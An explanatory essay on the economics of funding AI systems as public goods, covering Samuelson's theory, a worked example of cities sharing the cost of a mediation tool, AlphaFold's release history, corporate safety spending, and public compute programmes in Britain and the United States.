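# Funding AI systems whose main value is a public good

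## Why markets underpay for some AI systems

Some AI systems would benefit many people but earn their builders very little. Examples include software that helps a divided town settle a planning dispute, programs that check whether published scientific results hold up, and much research on making AI safer. Companies build some of these and give them away. Governments, foundations and nonprofit laboratories support others with grants, free computing time, prizes and promises to buy. All these arrangements respond to the same market failure, in which private buyers pay for less of such a system than would be worth having. Economists have had a formal theory of this failure since the 1950s. The failure has several causes, and a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

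### Rivalry and excludability

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if its supplier can keep out people who do not pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates rivalry with a grain of rice, which only one person can eat, and a Bruckner symphony, which any number can enjoy. A public good is neither rival nor excludable, and national defence is the usual example. Food is both rival and excludable, which makes it a private good. A film in a cinema is excludable but hardly rival (a "club good"), while fish in the sea are rival, but it is hard to stop people from catching them. The classification does not depend on who supplies the good, so a company can produce a public good, and governments often sell private ones.

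Both properties come in degrees, as Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report. They also change with technology. Anyone with a receiver could once pick up a radio broadcast, but digital broadcasters can lock out non-subscribers. Four AI systems fall at different places on the two scales.

| System | Does one user leave less for others? | Can the supplier keep out non-payers? |
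|---|---|---|
| Mediation tool, which gathers the views in a dispute and drafts terms the parties might accept | Hardly, for the software; yes, for the computers and staff behind each session | Yes, if the maker runs it behind a login; no, once the code is public |
| Checker of scientific claims | Each check takes computing time, but a published verdict serves any number of readers | Yes for the checking service, hardly for published verdicts |
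| Published safety method | No | No |
| Commercial chatbot | Somewhat, since each answer occupies processors | Yes, through accounts and subscriptions |

The safety method is the closest to a textbook public good. Once a laboratory publishes a way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, every competitor can adopt it, and people who have never heard of it are safer. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) draws on similar problems in climate change, nuclear safety and global health to examine how far the public-good framework applies to AI safety.

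The company largely chooses how excludable the chatbot is. The trained model is a file, and copying it takes nothing from anyone, but the company keeps customers paying by holding the file on its own servers. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025), a study of language models as "quasi-public goods", gives OpenAI an excludability score of 0.7 and Meta, which had released models for download, 0.25. These scores are the authors' judgements based on each firm's business model, so the ranking is more meaningful than the exact numbers.

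### Samuelson's condition and the hundred cities

A shopper compares the price of a loaf with what the loaf is worth to that shopper, and a market in which everybody does this produces roughly the right amount of bread. The comparison goes wrong for a good that everybody uses at once. One more unit benefits all the users together, so the right test adds up their benefits and sets the total against the cost. The American economist Paul Samuelson gave the rule its modern form in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). In money terms, the best amount of the good is the amount at which

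MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where MB is marginal benefit (what one more unit is worth to a given user), MC is the marginal cost of producing that unit, and n is the number of users. As long as the left side is larger, society gains by providing more. Samuelson's paper runs to two and a half pages and names no actual good that fits, as J. Daniel Hammond recounts in *The Economist as Social Physician*, a history of the theory. A year later Samuelson offered two: national defence and an outdoor circus.

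Suppose 100 cities each expect to gain $60,000 from a mediation tool over its lifetime, through shorter disputes and fewer lawsuits. The tool costs $2 million to build, leaving aside running costs for now. It is worth building, because together the cities would gain $6 million, three times the cost. But a city that built it alone would spend $2 million to gain $60,000.

Sharing the bill equally would cost each city $20,000 and leave it $40,000 better off. But a city that pays nothing while the others build and release the tool ends up $60,000 better off. This is free-riding, benefiting from a good while leaving others to pay for it. As few as 34 cities could cover the whole cost and still come out ahead by about $1,200 each, but the other 66 would gain $60,000 each, so cities would be reluctant to be among the 34.

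An improvement to the tool is likewise worth adding if its total benefit to all the cities exceeds its cost. A Spanish version that costs $30,000 and is worth $500 to each of the 100 cities meets this test because its total benefit is $50,000, while a feature with the same cost that is worth only $100 to each city fails because its total benefit is $10,000.

People free-ride less than the theory predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the standard laboratory game, in which each player receives some money and secretly decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If ten players receive €10 each and all contribute everything, each leaves with €20. If one player contributes nothing while the other nine contribute everything, that player leaves with €28, so a purely selfish player gives nothing. Real players typically contribute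 between 40% and 60% of the total that would be best for the group. Their contributions fall when the game repeats and rise when they can talk face to face. That is mildly encouraging for cities, which do talk to one another, but if they raise only half the money for a $2 million tool, they may still get no tool.

A funder also can't rely on asking the cities what the tool is worth. A city has a reason to name a low figure if the answer determines its bill, and a high one if someone else is paying. Samuelson thought this problem serious enough to write, in *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure* (1955), of "the fatal inability of any decentralized market or voting mechanism" to find the best outcome.

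Economists have since designed schemes that reward honesty, but they are expensive. Under the Groves-Clarke mechanism, each city bids its benefit minus its share of the cost, the funder builds the tool if the bids sum to at least zero, and each city receives a side payment equal to the sum of the other cities' bids. No city can gain by lying. But if 100 cities each honestly bid $40,000, the funder would owe each one $3.96 million, or $396 million in total, for a tool that costs $2 million to build. Variants avoid such payouts but waste money in other ways.

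### What charging fixes, and whom it leaves out

If a vendor keeps the tool on its own servers and sells access, any price between $20,000 and $60,000 attracts all 100 cities and covers the cost. At $50,000, the vendor takes in $5 million and makes a $3 million profit without a grant. A non-rival good can therefore still be profitable. Film streaming, for example, is also largely non-rival, and it is a large industry.

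The result changes if 30 of the cities have only $10,000 each to spend, although the tool would do $60,000 worth of good in each. At $50,000 the vendor still does well, selling to the other 70 for $3.5 million. The 30 poor cities go without, losing $1.8 million of benefit that would have cost almost nothing to provide. James Buchanan, another of the theory's founders, stated the textbook principle in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*: "Once produced, it will not be efficient to exclude any person". A vendor can recover part of the loss by offering poor cities a $10,000 price, if it can tell which cities are poor and stop the rest from claiming the discount.

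A government could instead pay the $2 million and release the tool free. But taxes discourage some useful activity, so a dollar of public money costs society more than a dollar. If it costs $1.30, the government's tool costs society $2.6 million, $600,000 more than the vendor's. Free release is worth the extra $600,000 if the vendor's price shuts out 30 cities, because it recovers $1.8 million, but not if the price shuts out only five, because it then recovers $300,000. The case for public money therefore depends on how many people a price would exclude, and that number differs widely between, say, a tool for planning departments and one for tenants' groups.

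### Four causes of underpayment

Free-riding and exclusion only partly explain why markets underpay for some AI systems. To know what kind of money would help, a funder has to separate four causes.

Some benefits go to people who never buy the system. Charging the free-riding cities solves the problem for them, but a settled dispute also helps outsiders the vendor does not charge, including neighbouring towns, local businesses and courts with fewer cases to hear. Suppose these outsiders gain $40,000 for each city that uses the tool, and the tool costs $7 million instead of $2 million. The total benefit is $10 million, but a vendor that charged the cities the full value of their own benefit would collect $6 million and lose $1 million. Someone has to pay on the outsiders' behalf, usually a higher level of government or a foundation. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) finds the same pattern in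 benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI models. Regulators, corporate purchasers and the public all rely on the results whether or not they paid for the test, so private spending on good tests falls short of their value.

Some would-be users have no money, a problem that also arises with ordinary goods such as bread. Paying a developer to invent something new will not help a city that cannot afford what already exists, but giving the city money or buying on its behalf will. Poverty also distorts measures of benefit based on what people would pay, because a rich city's convenience can outweigh a poor city's need. Samuelson's model handled this only by assuming a separate ethical judgement about how much each person's welfare counts. The makers of public goods can be short of money too. Nagar and Eaves (2025) observe in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* that universities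 and nonprofits capture little of the financial return on the knowledge they produce, and so cannot afford the processors they increasingly need to produce it. Public compute, which is capacity that a government pays for and allocates by application, may help them.

A third difficulty is that buyers often cannot judge quality. Imagine two checkers of scientific claims, one that catches 90% of errors and cost $1 million to develop, and one that catches 50% and cost $200,000. A journal editor who cannot tell them apart will pay the same for either, so the better one never earns back its extra cost. Subsidizing both makers does not help the editor tell the checkers apart. Independent testing does, but testers also struggle. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the limits of open-source AI, reports that outside researchers often cannot verify which version of a model they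 are testing or whether it matches the one the public uses. Good tests are also public goods, so they need their own funder.

Upkeep is also hard to fund. A $2 million tool might need $300,000 a year for security fixes, new languages and replacement of the underlying model. That is $3,000 per city, and each year every city has the same reason to let the others pay. Funders who paid for the launch may regard their job as finished. Tan and colleagues argue that safety work on open models needs sustained investment that volunteers and underfunded organisations cannot reliably supply. Upkeep is a bigger problem for benchmarks than for most software, because an old test stops distinguishing between models as they improve. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that replacing it gets more expensive just as the stakes of deploying AI rise. A long contract with a named maintainer, or an endowment, makes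 someone responsible for upkeep, which a one-off award of any size does not.

A single system can suffer from all four at once. The mediation tool plausibly does.

### Why a free download is still an impure public good

Releasing a model for anyone to download only partly gets round the exclusion problem. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download and run. An open-source model also comes with its code and enough information about its data for others to rebuild it. Downloading either kind leaves just as much for the next person. But inference, which means running the trained model to answer requests, takes processors, electricity and someone who knows how to set them up. These are ordinary private goods, and each use adds to the cost of processors and electricity. The model is therefore an impure public good, meaning one that can be shared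 only in part.

Tan and colleagues compare the situation to a library whose books are free to all but whose catalogue has grown so large that nobody can find anything without hiring a guide. The books are still a public good, while access to what is in them has become something closer to a club. (Some economists use "impure" more narrowly, for a public good that comes tied to a private good whose sale pays for it. The classic case is the British lighthouse, financed by dues on ships using the ports.)

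In the hundred-city example, suppose running the mediation tool costs each city $15,000 over the tool's life. The 30 poor cities have only $10,000 each, so they cannot use it even when the download is free. Serving each of them would produce $60,000 of benefit for $15,000 of computing, so the loss is $45,000 per city, or $1.35 million in total. A small model that runs on an office laptop would avoid nearly all of this loss, and is in practice much closer to a pure public good than a large model.

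The international system for certifying "digital public goods" has struggled to certify AI systems for related reasons. Stinckwich and colleagues report that the Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed body, had 241 verified entries in its registry at the start of 2026. A foreword to their report, published that July, states that no AI system had yet received formal recognition, though a few were under tentative review. The unresolved questions concern the openness of training data and proof that a system does no harm, so the lack of recognised AI systems is only indirect evidence about running costs. But the report does distinguish an open licence from real access, and it says most people lack data, computing and expertise.

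The theory can still apply to goods that are only partly public. In 1955 the economist Stephen Enke objected that most of what governments provide, such as highways, libraries and hospitals, gets worse as more people use it. Samuelson agreed that his pure case was an extreme and replied that many real goods were blends. For the part of a blend that people can share, Samuelson's sum applies and the efficient price of one more copy is zero. For the processors, the efficient price is what they cost, with help for users who cannot pay it. Tan and colleagues go further and want public institutions to build and sustain such systems. *Public AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, makes the same proposal.

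### Push, pull and additionality

Push funding, such as a grant or free computer time, is given up front. Pull funding, such as a prize or a purchase commitment, is promised up front but paid only for a result. If the project fails, the funder bears the loss under push funding, and the developer bears it under pull funding.

That makes pull funding attractive to a cautious treasury, but it suits some of the four causes badly. A prize paid in three years does not help a university group that cannot afford processors today. A pull funder must also be able to recognise success, which is difficult when quality is hard to judge. A prize for "a reliable checker of scientific claims", for example, is only as good as its test of reliability. Developers also worry that once they have spent their money, the buyer will bargain the price down, which is the hold-up problem that advance market commitments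 try to solve. Under push funding, by contrast, grantees already have the money, so they have less reason to finish, or to finish something that anyone wants.

Under either method, the results that matter are those that would not have happened without the funding. Economists and evaluators call this additionality. If a company would have published its safety method anyway to improve its reputation, a $1 million grant towards the work has bought nothing, however good the method is. Announced budgets, money spent and counts of working systems in use do not measure additionality. To estimate it, an evaluator needs some idea of what would have happened without the funding, which is rarely on record.

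The opposite concern is that public money merely replaces private money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most studies in other fields find little or no such crowding out, and two on American public radio estimate that each dollar of government spending displaces 12 to 19 cents of private giving. In a field experiment during one station's fund drive, callers pledged more when told of another donor's large gift. Crowding out may be greater among AI companies, because a company with shareholders has a strong incentive to let the government pay for research it would otherwise fund itself, whereas radio listeners may keep giving out of loyalty after a government grant arrives.

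### Whether a given funder will do better

Even when a market undersupplies something, a particular agency, foundation or company may not supply it well. Buchanan treated whether the market falls short and whether someone else would do better as separate questions, and gave the second its own chapter, *Which Goods Should Be Public*. *Paul Samuelson on Public Goods*, a history of Samuelson's writings on the subject, follows him from early optimism about scientific economics to a view he called nihilistic by the end of the 1960s.

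There are good reasons to doubt public provision. A government that gives a tool away lacks the signal a vendor gets from losing customers when its tool is poor, so it has to guess how much to spend each year and whether anyone would miss the tool. Officials may fund the applicants who lobby best. Free release can also drive out a vendor that was serving most cities adequately, leaving the public tool without a competitor. Tan and colleagues, who favour public provision, accept that inefficiency and capture are valid concerns, but point to the success of GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. These examples show that public bodies can do this kind of work, but because they were all successes, they are little guide to how often such projects fail.

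The hundred cities allow a rough estimate of how likely a publicly funded tool must be to succeed, again ignoring running costs. In this example, a government would spend $2 million of tax money, at a true cost of $2.6 million, and release the tool to all 100 cities. If a vendor would reliably deliver the tool to the 70 cities that can pay, for a net gain of $2.2 million, the government does better than the vendor only if it has more than an 80% chance of producing something the cities will use. If no vendor would build the tool, a chance of about 43% is enough.

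## What companies build and give away

Besides vendors and governments, companies that give their work away can also supply public goods. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gives away the predicted shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and AI companies publish safety methods that their competitors can copy the same day. Often the market for some other product rewards this work, and the company keeps giving it away for as long as that market makes it worthwhile.

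### Why a company gives work away

One motive for giving a model away is to sell a product that goes with it. Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup, released its Inkling models in 2026 for anyone to download, and it sells Tinker, a service for adapting such models to particular uses. Everyone who downloads Inkling is a possible Tinker customer. Mark Zuckerberg gave Meta's version of this reasoning in a 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, writing that Meta lost little by releasing its models because its business did not depend on selling access to them. A year later he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it released.

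Openness also helps with hiring, because many researchers want to publish. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared the job offers that individual young biologists had received and found that employers who let their scientists publish offered lower salaries. A company may therefore recover part of the cost of a free release by paying its researchers less. It may also gain a reputation that reassures customers and officials.

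Regulation makes some voluntary public-good work mandatory. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that California and New York already require some of the safety practices it recommends. The proposal would also require regular risk reports and outside evaluation. A company that already does such work benefits when the law makes its rivals pay for it too.

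Companies also share the risk of one another's accidents. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities set up a body to inspect their plants, since another accident anywhere could have threatened all of them. Suppose a safety method costs $8 million and would spare AI companies $40 million in expected losses and the public another $200 million. A company that bears 30% of the industry's losses would save $12 million and so would pay for the method alone, but one that bears 10% would save only $4 million and would not. If the method cost $60 million, even all the companies together would not pay for it, although it would be worth $240 million to society.

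### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. In November 2020, in a blind contest that biologists hold every two years, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments do.

DeepMind published the method in July 2021, in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper and colleagues), and released the code for any use. It first restricted the trained weights to non-commercial users, then lifted that restriction in early 2022. It also opened a database with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a publicly funded data centre near Cambridge. The database started with about 350,000 predicted structures, covering nearly all human proteins, and a year later held more than 200 million, close to every protein scientists had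 catalogued. Anyone may copy the entries, even for profit, if they give credit.

The AlphaFold model is free, but running it takes processors and some skill, so the model is an impure public good. DeepMind ran it once for each protein and stored the predicted structures in the database, so a laboratory without processors needs only a web browser. Storing answers works because many biologists want the same ones. It would help much less with a mediation tool, since every dispute is different.

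DeepMind's *AlphaFold: Five Years of Impact* (2025) reports that more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used AlphaFold, including more than a million in low- and middle-income countries. That is strong evidence of use, though the count does not separate occasional users from those who rely on the tool. The company also cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, in which AlphaFold 2 users submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Some of that gap may exist because productive laboratories adopt new tools early.

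Google did not pay for everything behind AlphaFold. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a free archive of structures that scientists had determined over five decades, largely with public money. A University of Washington group led by David Baker published a less accurate program, RoseTTAFold, on the same day as the AlphaFold paper. Without DeepMind, biologists would probably have had a similar program later, but perhaps not the 200 million predicted structures.

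AlphaFold 3, announced in May 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including drugs. This time DeepMind published the paper without the code. It offered a free website for non-commercial work instead. At first the site allowed only ten predictions a day and a fixed list of small molecules, so chemists could not test their own drug candidates. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. In November 2024 the company released the code for non-commercial use and began giving the weights to academics who applied.

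| Release | Who may use it | What Google can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 code and weights | Anyone, for any purpose | Later versions |
| Structure database | Anyone, for any purpose | New predictions and help with upkeep |
| AlphaFold 3 website | Non-commercial users, up to a daily limit | The whole service |
| AlphaFold 3 weights | Academics whom Google approves, for non-commercial work | Approval of new applicants |

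The business had changed between the two versions. Google's parent company, Alphabet, founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to discover drugs with AI, and Isomorphic signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis in January 2024. A model that predicts how drugs bind is close to what Isomorphic sells. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, told *Nature* that the company had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's commercial work. In February 2026 Isomorphic described an even more accurate system but did not release it.

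An open licence protects users of the version already released. Google cannot recall the copies of AlphaFold 2 on other people's computers, and outsiders can build substitutes for what it withholds, as the OpenFold consortium has done. But nobody can make Google release the next model or keep a free website running. The same is true of DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements a divided group might agree on. A city that relied on a company's free mediation tool would have to consider what happens once the company starts selling one.

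### Safety research as a partly private good

A company needs some safety research for its own product. Customers will not pay for an agent that deletes their files, and a chatbot that helps a user build a weapon exposes its maker to lawsuits. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps its safety research and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) in-house because the work has both public benefit and "for-profit value".

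In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of training from human feedback. People compare two samples of a system's behaviour, and the system learns to produce more of what they prefer. The researchers were working on safety, but the technique later helped make ChatGPT a usable product. Because they had published it, OpenAI's competitors could use it too.

Companies gain much less from other work, such as testing a rival's model for dangerous biological knowledge, studying how several companies' agents behave together, or publishing a test that their own next model may fail. The private return on a reliable method for detecting deception falls in between, because its inventor needs it too. Outside funding adds the least to work that a company needs for its own product, such as making its chatbot refuse dangerous requests more reliably.

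Company law can widen the range of benefits that managers may consider. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for a planned sale of shares, says the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose. Such a duty permits spending on work that mostly helps rivals, but does not set an amount.

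### What companies spend on safety

No comparable public figures exist for the major companies' annual safety spending or safety staff. American accounting rules require a company to disclose the total cost of its research and development, but not the share spent on safety, and companies define "safety" differently. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety across the whole field, not just at the major companies.

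Computing may be easier to compare. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate it, and includes a snapshot from inside the company. Even a good measure of computing would leave out salaries, and it would still require deciding what counts as safety.

The most concrete recent sum appears in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate advanced models. If spread evenly, that is at least $200 million a year each. The figure is a forecast, not a record of spending, and it covers evaluation rather than all safety research. The evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, though the company acknowledges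 that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

An earlier promise gives reason for caution. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors.

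### The AI Safety Fund

If each company gains too little from a piece of safety research to pay for it alone, several can share the cost. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up a fund for this in October 2023. The Forum's web page *AI Safety Fund* gives the fund's size as more than $10 million. Part of that came from philanthropists, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, so the four companies contributed less than the total.

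The AI Safety Fund has made two rounds of grants. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes the first, in 2024, when the fund approached researchers itself and supported only work on models already in use. For later grants it invited open applications. In one call, on biological and computer security, it planned eight to ten grants of $350,000 to $600,000. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, names 11 recipients in the second round, chosen from over 100 proposals, who had received more than $5 million between them, or about $450,000 each. The announcement came roughly a year after the calls for proposals, a long time in a field where models change every few months.

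Some of the money has produced working tools. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reports that the fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical questions about laboratory work with viruses that the nonprofit SecureBio and its collaborators completed in 2025. In the paper that introduced the test, expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% on the test. OpenAI and xAI have since reported results on SecureBio's virology questions when releasing models. A modest pooled grant therefore helped produce the sort of good that each company would rather someone else paid for.

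The fund's administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum now runs the fund directly. It plans to spend what remains on narrow projects aimed at urgent obstacles. Its page lists no balance or new contributions. A fund of this size can pay for a few good tests, but it is about 1% of what Anthropic alone expects to invest in evaluation.

### The Gates Foundation and Anthropic

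In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a four-year, $200 million partnership for health, education and economic mobility. According to Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters, Anthropic's half consists of Claude usage credits and its technical staff's time. The foundation's half consists of grants, programme design and expertise, so the cash comes from the foundation and amounts to no more than about $100 million.

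A credit costs its donor less than its face value. If $10 million of Claude use at list price costs Anthropic $4 million in computing, Anthropic gives up $4 million, plus whatever the recipients would otherwise have paid it. Neither the announcement nor Dastin's report breaks Anthropic's half down into credits and staff time, so outsiders cannot work out what the gift costs the company.

The partners promise several goods that anyone could use. Anthropic lists datasets of local crops, tests of how well models handle farming and health questions, and knowledge graphs for teaching, which map how ideas or skills depend on one another. It also plans to look for treatments for HPV and pre-eclampsia, which drug companies have found less commercially attractive. It said the first public goods for education would appear before the end of 2026.

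As of early December, there is no clear public record of a finished dataset, test or application that this money paid for. Claude is used in African health work. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) says that the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a day, but the company's account of that work does not credit the partnership. An evaluator should not credit the partnership with the language-data coalition described in Pollard's *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (2026) either. The foundation convened 60 organisations for it in September, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The coalition's governance was still under discussion.

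The sums are also modest beside the foundation's other plans. Bishop (2026) reports in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* that it has committed at least $1 billion to AI over two years, an average of at least $500 million a year. The foundation's half of the Anthropic partnership averages $25 million a year.

Anthropic has since pledged to put 5% of its stock into a new Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve, and its board could add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The company will wholly own the fund and mentions donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people as possible uses. It has not promised to spend any particular portion of the fund on AI systems that are public goods.

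### Whether gifts steer research towards the donor

A donor that gives its own product influences what recipients do with the gift. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers safety researchers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for work on open-weight models. A researcher whose better idea requires a different tool or a paid assistant cannot use the credits for those expenses. Anthropic's partnership with the Gates Foundation likewise includes improving Claude for farming and using it in tutoring tools. Schools and ministries that build on Claude may later find it expensive to switch.

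The partners have a reasonable reply. Janet Zhou, a director at the Gates Foundation, told Dastin that the emphasis on public goods came partly from governments' fears of "proprietary lock-in". A labelled collection of speech in an African language can improve any company's model. Some research also needs access that only the company can give. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) concedes that the analyses AI companies publish often answer the company's questions rather than those of outside researchers. In Anthropic's pilot, three outside groups designed studies of how people use Claude, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed it.

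Donors can also leave the conclusions to the researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* reports that the teams OpenAI is funding keep control of their conclusions and can publish negative findings. OpenAI still chose the subject, though. The AI Safety Fund pays for work by independent groups, but none of the 11 projects in its second round appears from its title to examine how the companies behind the fund run their own safety work.

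The objection is therefore stronger against some gifts than others, and a funder can ask whether the result would still work with a competitor's model. The crop datasets should, but a tutoring app that runs only on Claude would not, even if it teaches well. When the partnership's four years end in 2030, a ministry that relies on such an app will have to pay for its own usage, find another donor or pay to rebuild the app on a different model.

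## Public computing programmes

Governments can also provide computing power directly. A university group that uses public compute does not depend on one company's credits. The United States and Britain each run a national programme, the European Union has a network of centres, and some American states have their own schemes. Because processor time is limited and is not allocated by price, officials need another way to choose between, for example, a cancer laboratory and a team testing chatbots.

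### From a call to GPU-hours

A programme first needs machines, which the government can buy, borrow from companies or rent. Britain bought Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. The American programme borrows some of its machines from companies. *Cloud access call*, a British pilot from July 2026, offered successful applicants credits to spend with commercial cloud providers.

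An agency then invites applications. In summer 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder of research, offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI. A GPU-hour is one hour of use of one graphics processor, and 8 million is about a sixth of what the machine could supply in a year running nonstop. UKRI's *AI open access call* let each project request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours, to use over six or twelve months, but offered no money. Universities, companies and public bodies could apply in six priority areas, ranging from fusion energy to medical research. Applications closed on 17 July, and the earliest projects could start on 24 August.

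The applicants review one another, a method called distributed peer review. Each receives up to five proposals and has three or four weeks to rate each from one to five stars, with written reasons. Reviewers consider whether a project is credible and ambitious, whether it needs the machine, whether the team has used such processors before, and how it will handle ethical questions. According to *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, applicants who miss the deadline, or who repeatedly give low scores without good reason, forfeit their application. UKRI also divides reviewers into pools so that their scores cannot affect their own ranking, which removes an obvious reason to mark down a rival. Reviewers may still lack the expertise to judge a proposal outside their field, such as a fusion researcher reviewing one in medicine.

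UKRI then sorts the proposals into three tiers and uses a partial lottery. Suppose one pool has 2 million GPU-hours. Top-tier proposals request 1.5 million in total, and all succeed. Middle-tier proposals request 3 million, so a draw decides which of them share the remaining 500,000. Only proposals above a quality threshold enter the draw. The case for a lottery is that reviewers can usually tell a strong proposal from a weak one, but their scores are a poor guide when two proposals are nearly equal.

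Officials from UKRI and the business and science department make the final decision. Users then run their work within quotas, which stop any one project from crowding out the rest. The government can pause a project if an urgent national need arises. UKRI's guidance for the call does not specify what a project must report when it ends, and most of the public evidence on results comes from a survey of users.

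DSIT and UKRI's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2025) describes a smaller route that offers first-time users up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months. Using it can also help them in the larger call, which counts earlier experience in an applicant's favour.

### What an allocation would cost

UKRI offered projects up to 150,000 GPU-hours under a mid-sized route that closed in January 2026, enough to run about 34 chips continuously for six months. Cloud companies have in recent years rented out comparable chips for very roughly $2 to $4 an hour. At $3 an hour, the maximum allocation is worth $450,000, about the same as an average grant in the AI Safety Fund's second round.

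It looks much smaller beside a large training run. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took 30.8 million GPU-hours on similar chips. Leading models have grown since. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes a frontier training run as using tens of thousands of processors for weeks or months. The last column of the table assumes 50,000 processors running for 90 days, or 108 million GPU-hours.

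| Allocation | GPU-hours | Price at $3 an hour | Share of the Llama 3.1 run | Share of an assumed frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-time user, maximum | 10,000 | $30,000 | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Mid-sized project | 150,000 | $450,000 | 0.5% | 0.14% |
| Largest project in the 2026 call | 1.4 million | $4.2 million | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| The whole 2026 call | 8 million | $24 million | 26% | 7% |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 47.7 million | $143 million | 155% | 44% |

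None of these allocations is large enough to train a frontier model. A mid-sized project can adapt an existing open-weight model, train a small one or run a long series of safety tests. Two of UKRI's largest allocations would cover the 2.8 million GPU-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using for the final training run of its V3 model, though not the failed experiments before it. V3 was among the best open-weight models when it came out in December 2024.

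The gap between public and company computing is far wider than the gap between a single project and a single training run. *UK public-sector AI compute*, an online tracker, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that America's frontier data centres hold the equivalent of about 4.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. That is roughly 760 times as many as Isambard-AI has. The comparison slightly overstates the companies' research capacity, since they use many of those chips to answer customers' requests.

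### The American pilot

The American programme is much smaller than originally planned. In 2020, Congress ordered a task force to design a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The task force's final report proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years to widen the range of people who do AI research, and listed auditing, testing and AI safety among the fields that would benefit (NAIRR Task Force, 2023).

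Congress did not provide that money. In October 2023 President Biden instead gave the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, 90 days to launch a pilot. The pilot opened in January 2024 with pooled existing resources. Bates reports in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* that NSF worked with 12 other federal agencies and more than 25 companies and nonprofits. The government offered time on supercomputers at universities and national laboratories. Corporate contributors included Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. At the launch Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing, software and support, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Such gifts probably cost the donors less than their face value, as with the credits in Anthropic's partnership with the Gates Foundation.

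The allocations differ widely in kind, which a count of projects does not show. A University of Michigan team used Nvidia's and Microsoft's cloud services with OpenAI's models to look for materials that store energy. David Baker's protein group in Washington, which built RoseTTAFold, received 5,000 hours on a Texas supercomputer. Southern Oregon University, which has few computers of its own, used the pilot to teach undergraduates the basics of machine learning.

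The count has nonetheless grown quickly, from more than 150 awards by late 2024 to about 900 research teams and educators in the first two and a half years. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives the second figure and reports that the recipients came from all 50 states. NSF reports more than 800 research projects, along with thousands of "innovators and students", and says that some of the work might have been "difficult or impossible to pursue" without the pilot. That is plausible for Southern Oregon and less so for a Nobel laureate's laboratory, but neither source says how many projects would have found computing elsewhere.

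Owners can also take back the machines they lend. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026. On 1 September, NSF extended the programme by announcing an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with a partner centre in Texas. Bruch puts the award at $35 million over five years.

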